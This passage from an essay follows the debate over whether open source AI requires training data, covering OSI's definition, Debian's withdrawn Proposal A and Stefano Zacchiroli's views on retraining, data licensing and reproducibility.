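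The Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) best examples are datasets that their creators did release, such as the Pile, which EleutherAI used to train its Pythia models. The Pile went offline after allegations of copyright infringement, although it appears to be legal to share in Japan. In its 2024 explanation, OSI asked whether a model trained on such data would be open source only in Japan, and whether it would lose that status once the data disappeared. OSI also mentioned federated learning, in which institutions train a model together while each keeps its own records, so no combined dataset exists. It suspected that proprietary developers had trained on the same questionable material as the Pile. Developers who publish their data are easier to sue, so a strict rule would put open developers at a disadvantage.

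These are good reasons not to require every developer to redistribute all their training data. But they do not make a description equivalent to the data, and they do not justify the text of version 1.0, which lets developers withhold data they could lawfully share.

### Whether a strict rule would leave only a niche

OSI also fears that requiring the full training data would confine open source AI to models trained only on open data, a niche it expects to be "tiny". A participant in *Training data access* predicted that few such models would exist beyond "toy examples or research models", and doubted that anyone could train a competitive language model entirely on material under free terms.

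The size of the niche depends on the rule. More models would qualify if developers had to let others access the data than if all the data had to be open data. Zacchiroli described the fight he lost as being over access.

Some models would still have qualified as open source AI if the definition had required access to training data. Pythia and Ai2's OLMo, two of the five models that passed OSI's validation, were released with their datasets. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne et al., 2025) describes other projects that build models in public. BigScience brought together over 1,000 contributors from 66 countries to develop the language model BLOOM, and also produced an open dataset, ROOTS. Marin, a newer project, opens its entire development process from the first day. However, an access rule would make a model's status depend on its data staying online,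 as the Pile shows.

An open-data rule would exclude much more. Ai2 first released OLMo's dataset, Dolma, under a restrictive license and later chose a permissive one. OSI believes that Dolma still has the same legal uncertainties as the Pile, because a license on the collection does not settle the rights to the documents inside it. Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, is an attempt to avoid this problem. Di Cosmo reports that Apertus, a language model from the Swiss institutions EPFL, ETH and CSCS, uses code from Common Pile and from an earlier collection, The Stack. This shows that developers of a substantial model can draw part of their data from documented public collections, but not that they could have done without the rest, which is what the forum participant doubted.

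Even a few models with open data could reach most users if they were popular, since research cited by Linåker and colleagues shows that 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kuhn (2024) objected to basing the definition on the current scarcity of released datasets. He accused OSI of fitting its definition to existing systems and wanted it to publish recommendations instead. Kuhn considered freely licensed public training data the ideal, but he was not sure it was the only way to respect users' rights.

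In September 2024, participants in the Open Source Initiative (OSI) forum discussed a compromise with one label for systems with open data and another for systems whose developers had legitimate reasons to withhold it. A participant with the username "zack", the name Zacchiroli uses in his email address, supported the idea because it would encourage developers to move up to the better label. According to OSI's summary, zack doubted that anyone could verify the claims.

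### What the definition would change for Llama

Zacchiroli defends the definition on the grounds that it would demand a lot of Meta even without the data, starting with a new license for Llama. He objected to the existing license, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request permission from Meta. Jonathan Carter thought that Meta could keep such a condition and still comply with the definition. Zacchiroli (2024) replied that the definition requires "OSI-approved terms" for the weights, and that any terms that violate the Open Source Definition would disqualify the model. He explained that OSI had avoided the word "license" because lawyers pointed out that it may not be possible to license a table of numbers. OSI's published answers support him, since they require the terms to guarantee all four freedoms.

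A compliant Llama would let outsiders study Meta's filters, reuse its training code, download the public part of the data and train a model of their own without asking permission. They could not search the private part of the data for planted examples, or remove a document from it and retrain. These limits support Zacchiroli's view that such a release would be second best. He added, in a passage that Carter (2024) quotes, that Meta was lobbying European regulators to adopt its own, looser meaning of open source AI.

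### StarCoder2 and The Stack v2

StarCoder2, a model that generates program code, shows how developers can identify training data exactly without distributing copies. The BigCode project trained it on The Stack v2, a dataset built from the Software Heritage archive. The archive gives each file an identifier, called a SWHID, which is computed from the file's contents and changes if even one character changes. A developer can therefore publish a list of identifiers, and a recipient can fetch the files from the archive and confirm that they are the ones used in training. Di Cosmo concludes that this method makes transparency easy, with "no need to share petabytes of data".

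Zacchiroli calls this property identifiability, and considers it the next major requirement for reuse and modification once data is publicly available. It solves the problem of stale links and missing versions, as long as the archive survives. It doesn't help with a hospital's records, because an identifier is useless to someone who isn't allowed to have the file.

Zacchiroli was still "not completely satisfied" with the result, for two reasons. BigCode released the model under a RAIL license, which forbids certain uses, such as spreading false information to harm others. He acknowledged that this was usual for "open" models at the time. The dataset also includes publicly available code without an explicit license, whereas The Stack v1 contained only permissively licensed code.

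The Open Source AI Definition addresses only the restrictive model license. OSI expects that StarCoder2 would probably qualify if BigCode changed its legal terms, even if the dataset still contained the unlicensed code. That code is a problem for anyone who wants to redistribute the data. Di Cosmo found identification easy but called reuse "tricky" because it is often unclear who owns a source file and what others may do with it.

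## What the argument requires of Debian, and where Zacchiroli hesitates

Debian has to decide whether to accept a model into its main archive without the training data. In January 2025, when Mo Zhou was preparing a vote on this, Zacchiroli welcomed the idea. He wrote in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* that a ruling would be useful outside the project too, because Debian is "one of the important gatekeepers" of free software. He added that Debian's existing AI policy was not an official position, though many people took it for one.

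Debian divides its packages into sections. The main section holds the free operating system. The contrib section holds free programs that need something from outside main, and non-free holds works that fail the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG). Debian hosts contrib and non-free but does not count them as part of its system.

### Proposal A and its rivals

Discussion of the general resolution, a vote of all Debian developers, opened on 21 April 2025. Zhou's Proposal A, which eight developers seconded, would have barred from main any model "released under DFSG-compatible license without original training data or program". According to Debian's record, the proposal left open whether such models could go in non-free. Ian Jackson supported it but found its wording ambiguous. He read it as requiring both the training data and the training program to be in main. On that reading, a model would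 be kept out of main if its data were freely licensed but available only on someone else's server.

Zhou expected the rule to exclude nearly every useful model. In an appendix that Debian publishes, Zhou described a "temporary paradox". Individual programmers could write the text editor Emacs and declare it free software, but volunteers cannot easily train a large model and do the same.

Thorsten Glaser's stricter draft, *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025), would require every work used in training to be available, open to inspection and under a free license. Debian would also have to train the model while building the package, or be able to rebuild it with an effectively identical result. Debian could not accept a model even in its non-free section if the developers had trained it on works they had not obtained and used legally.

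Sam Hartman's alternative was looser and let weights serve as the preferred form for modification. In some cases it would have accepted a model that came with only the tools for further training, if the model's developers actually modify it that way. Aigars Mahinovs suggested in *Proposal Alternative* that Debian endorse the Open Source AI Definition.

Zhou (2025), in *withdrawing Proposal A* on 8 May, called the community "underprepared" and said that people with other views had too little time to draft their own options. Developers also did not know which packages the rule would affect, so Zhou planned to scan the archive for files that might contain weights. Zhou also planned to use a Raspberry Pi to plant a backdoor in a toy model and see how people would repair the model with only the weights.

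Hartman's option had too few seconders, and Hartman (2025) formally withdrew it the same day in *Withdrawing my option*. Under Debian's constitution, a resolution is cancelled once it has no options left, as someone noted in a reply to Zhou. Russ Allbery had been unsure how to vote, partly because Proposal A did not say when it would take effect and a new Debian release was approaching. Allbery (2025), writing in *withdrawing Proposal A*, thought the withdrawal was right but still expected a vote at some point.

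Debian has not settled the question since. In November 2025 Pappacoda described the project as still "rethinking its guidelines for AI", and in February Glaser (2026) resubmitted the stricter proposal in *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions*. The resolution that Debian adopted in August 2026 covers contributors' use of generative AI in their work for the project, not which models Debian may distribute.

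### Where the data would go

Zacchiroli had already raised practical questions about Proposal A on 8 February 2025, in *when will we rebuild AI-based software from sources/datasets?*. He called the proposal his "favorite one at the moment" and said his questions were not arguments against it. He wanted rough answers before the vote because Debian had left such details until afterwards in earlier resolutions and had not liked the result.

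He chose two models small enough to fit in the archive along with their data:

| | GNU Backgammon | Assumed photo classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | under 1 MiB | about 1 GiB |
| Training data | about 80 MiB | about 10 GiB |
| Status | Debian already ships the network, without the data | might one day be part of a program such as digiKam |

The backgammon figures are real. For the classifier, Zacchiroli took the model's size from Moondream, an existing image model, and guessed the size of the data. He says the guess is probably far too low.

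Debian builds its installable packages from source packages, which hold the code. GNU Backgammon's training data could go into its source package. Zacchiroli expected the classifier to be harder, because its developers would probably leave the data out of their releases. Debian could add the data to the classifier's source package or make a separate source package for it. It could also set up special hosting, to spare the servers that mirror the archive, or point to an outside host. In May he returned to the option of an outside host and asked what Debian would do with a package already in main if its data disappeared.

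Large weights are a problem for the installed packages too. Some programs download their model when the user first runs them, which keeps it out of Debian's archive. Zacchiroli disliked relying on this because not every program would do it, Debian might end up hosting some large models anyway, and users would have to handle the risks of installation themselves.

### When Debian would retrain

Storing the data does not show that it produced the weights, so Zacchiroli also asked when Debian would retrain models. He set aside those that Debian could never afford to retrain and considered three schedules for retraining the others.

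Debian could never retrain models, but Zacchiroli thought this unwise for the reason he gave when discussing XZ Utils. It could instead retrain them at every build, perhaps after buying a dozen graphics processors. This would be expensive and harm the environment, but it appealed to him because it would probably lead Debian to separate models from the programs that use them. The classifier's data would have its own source package, marked as needing special hardware, and the photo program would depend on the resulting model. Debian could then correct the program's menus without retraining the classifier.

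The third schedule was a compromise in which Debian would retrain models occasionally, for example once per release. Zacchiroli compared this to bootstrapping a compiler. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so building one requires an existing compiler for that language. Debian does not repeat this process from scratch each time, but motivated developers can. He suggested a standard command in Debian's build instructions that would recreate a model from its data.

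On any retraining schedule, the new weights would usually differ from the old ones. Developers can repeat the random choices made in training by recording the seed, but rounding is harder to control. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. But if it adds the two 4s first, 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, and each small difference in rounding carries over into the next training step.

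Debian tries to make its packages reproducible, so that anyone can rebuild one and get exactly the same file. Zacchiroli expected packages that retrain models to fail this test for the foreseeable future, which was another reason to keep them separate. Glaser's draft would allow differences that experts judge to have no functional effect. That standard is clear enough for a program whose files were linked in a different order. But two networks with slightly different weights may label a few photos differently, and somebody would have to decide how many such differences are too many.

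### The backgammon data

Zacchiroli looked for the training materials of GNU Backgammon, which should have been an easy case. He reported on 27 April, in *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, that he had needed help from the project's mailing list and had received some of the links only in private mail. The training program was apparently under version 3 of the GPL, but the data had no declared license. He downloaded everything but could not run it, and the first obstacle was that the code was written for Python 2, which is obsolete. He thought GNU Backgammon might be able to stay in main under Proposal A if someone put in a lot of work and reproduced the training at least once.

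The missing license may not matter legally, since records of backgammon games are probably facts that nobody can own. This only partly reassured Zacchiroli. Debian's reviewers normally approve a license once and apply that decision to every package that uses it. For data without a license, they would have to decide each time whether copyright applied, and he warned that this "scales much less". Allbery added that this is hard to decide even for games, because commentary on a chess game can be under copyright although the moves are not.

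Allbery once maintained the GNU Backgammon package and often patched its code, but never thought of changing the training data to fix a bug. This is one maintainer's experience with one program, but it counts against the idea that people prefer to edit the data. The model is also small enough that the cost of retraining probably doesn't explain the choice. Allbery still found it "pleasingly ideologically coherent" to treat weights as compiled output and data as their source. Allbery's doubt was practical, since a strict rule might force Debian to give up software that uses machine learning, including kinds that are older and more useful than language models.

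### Data that nobody can free

On 5 May Allbery compared a model whose developers had deliberately deleted the data to a compiled program whose author had destroyed the source code. Zacchiroli shared this objection but asked about a case where the data is available, perhaps even to the public, and unclear licensing prevents developers who want to distribute it from doing so. In *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data*, he called non-open data "less nasty" than non-free code, because programmers can rewrite code but there is some data that nobody can recreate and free. He therefore hesitated to give up free models trained on non-free data.

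The argument works better as a defence of developers than as proof that their users are free. A hospital that may not publish its patients' scans has done nothing wrong, unlike a company that keeps its code secret to hold on to its customers. But that company's customers can at least write replacement code. If nobody can replace the scans, people who want to retrain the hospital's model depend on the hospital permanently.

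Allbery accepted the ethical distinction but thought it made no difference to what belongs in main. Free software projects often contain parts under unclear licenses, and Debian excludes those parts even when nobody has behaved badly. Allbery considered a model trained on non-free data "definitionally non-free" and saw no need for Debian to host it, since users could get it elsewhere. Allbery wanted source code not only to put users on an equal footing with the developers but also to make software transparent and open to audit.

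Debian already treats other data this way. Simon McVittie gave the example of Alien Arena, a game with a free engine but non-free textures and models. Debian puts the engine in contrib and the artwork in non-free, while Fedora and Mageia put both in their equivalents of main.

Clint Adams then described a hypothetical accessibility tool that moves the mouse pointer by tracking the user's face. Its developers trained it on 75 gigabytes of images from Disney films and will not release the images because they fear a lawsuit. Adams asked whether Debian should remove the tool, have it download its models from an address that might stop working, or assemble 75 gigabytes of free, labeled images.

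Zacchiroli thought that Proposal A would probably win, and that maintainers would then either patch such programs to download their models or stop maintaining them. He did not see how this would give users more freedom, since they would have the models "anyway, probably automatically". Maintainers would have more work, and security and mirroring would get worse. People content with fine-tuning would no longer find what they needed in Debian.

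Zhou makes the same prediction in an appendix but judges the outcome the opposite way. Zhou writes that downloading models is common practice and no problem for users, and sees an advantage in Debian's mirrors not having to carry models of 10 gigabytes or more. Neither Zhou nor Zacchiroli had evidence of how many packages would be affected, which Zhou's scan was supposed to find out.

Debian could take a middle course, similar to its treatment of Alien Arena, by moving the face tracker to contrib and, if it had permission to redistribute the models, putting them in non-free. Proposal A did not rule this out, though Glaser's proposal might have because of the Disney images. Users would still get the models from Debian's mirrors and could fine-tune them where the type of model allows it. That would answer much of Zacchiroli's objection about security and downloads. But the face tracker, an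 accessibility tool, would no longer be part of Debian proper, and people who install only from main would not find it.

### The life-saving system

Zacchiroli had described a similar conflict over the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) in his March 2025 talk. He imagined that the definition required every dataset to be open, and that a country allowed only free software in its public sector, and therefore only AI systems that met the definition. The country could not use a system that reliably saved lives if its developers had trained it on data that was not open. Zacchiroli said this was "no proof that OSAID should not be stricter", only evidence of difficult ethical choices.

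He was right not to claim more. The strict definition prevents the country from using the system only because the country's own law allows no exceptions, and it could change that law. Its public hospitals also couldn't use a life-saving program whose code was secret, yet few supporters of free software would loosen their definition for that reason. The main difference is that the program's owner could publish the code, while the AI system's developers may be legally unable to publish the records. The example also tests a requirement for open data, which is stricter than the requirement for access that Zacchiroli had fought for, although confidential patient records would meet neither.

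As an alternative, he mentioned grading systems by how much their developers release, an approach that OSI decided against. His example was the scheme that White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, proposed, which has three classes:

| Class | What the developers release |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | The model architecture, final weights, evaluation results and documentation, including a summary of the data |
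| II, Open Tooling | Everything in Class III, plus the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data |
| I, Open Science | Everything in Class II, plus the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper and intermediate checkpoints |

A government could require Class I in general and accept Class II for a medical system with confidential records. A system that meets the Open Source AI Definition without releasing its data cannot be graded above Class II, so the grade would distinguish it from systems that do release their data, while the definition gives both the same label.

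Zacchiroli called this a "degrees of freedoms" approach, but White and colleagues warn against reading their classes as degrees of openness. The classes measure completeness, meaning how many components the developers release. A model is still either open or not, and one whose weights have a restrictive license gets no class. The training datasets are an exception, since Class I allows them under any license or none. GNU Backgammon's unlicensed data would meet that requirement but would still be a problem for Debian's reviewers. Even with these classes, Debian would have to choose which one to require for main.

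### Whether Zacchiroli changed his mind

On 15 May 2025, after the exchange with Allbery, Zacchiroli still held that only the full dataset and pipeline allow the most general changes to a model. In the same message, he treated "where do we put the bar" for main as a separate question.

He did become less certain about that second question. Proposal A was his favorite in February, and by May he was listing the harm it would do. But he already disliked automatic downloads in February, so his view changed less than this suggests. He was also thinking of different models in February. In *A Different Take on AI* (2025), written the day before he named his favorite, he asked Debian not to concentrate on large language models, and both of his examples came with data that Debian could store. The models that made him hesitate in May had data that Debian could not legally distribute or could not obtain.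 He never said that he had turned against Proposal A or how he would have voted.

His last known messages on training data date from that month. In the 2026 vote on AI-assisted contributions, he seconded an option that would have allowed them under conditions such as disclosure, but the option does not address what counts as a model's source.

Debian's rules make it hard to separate the two questions. Clause 2 of the DFSG requires source code, so if the training data is part of the source, a model without it fails, however good the developers' reasons for withholding it. Zacchiroli's suggestion that one model may have several "source codes" could avoid this result. He wrote in May that people who only want to fine-tune would miss "the full sources (that are enough for their needs)", which treats the weights and tools as a complete source for those users. Debian would then have to decide whose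 needs main should meet, and his argument about the most general changes favors people who want to retrain.
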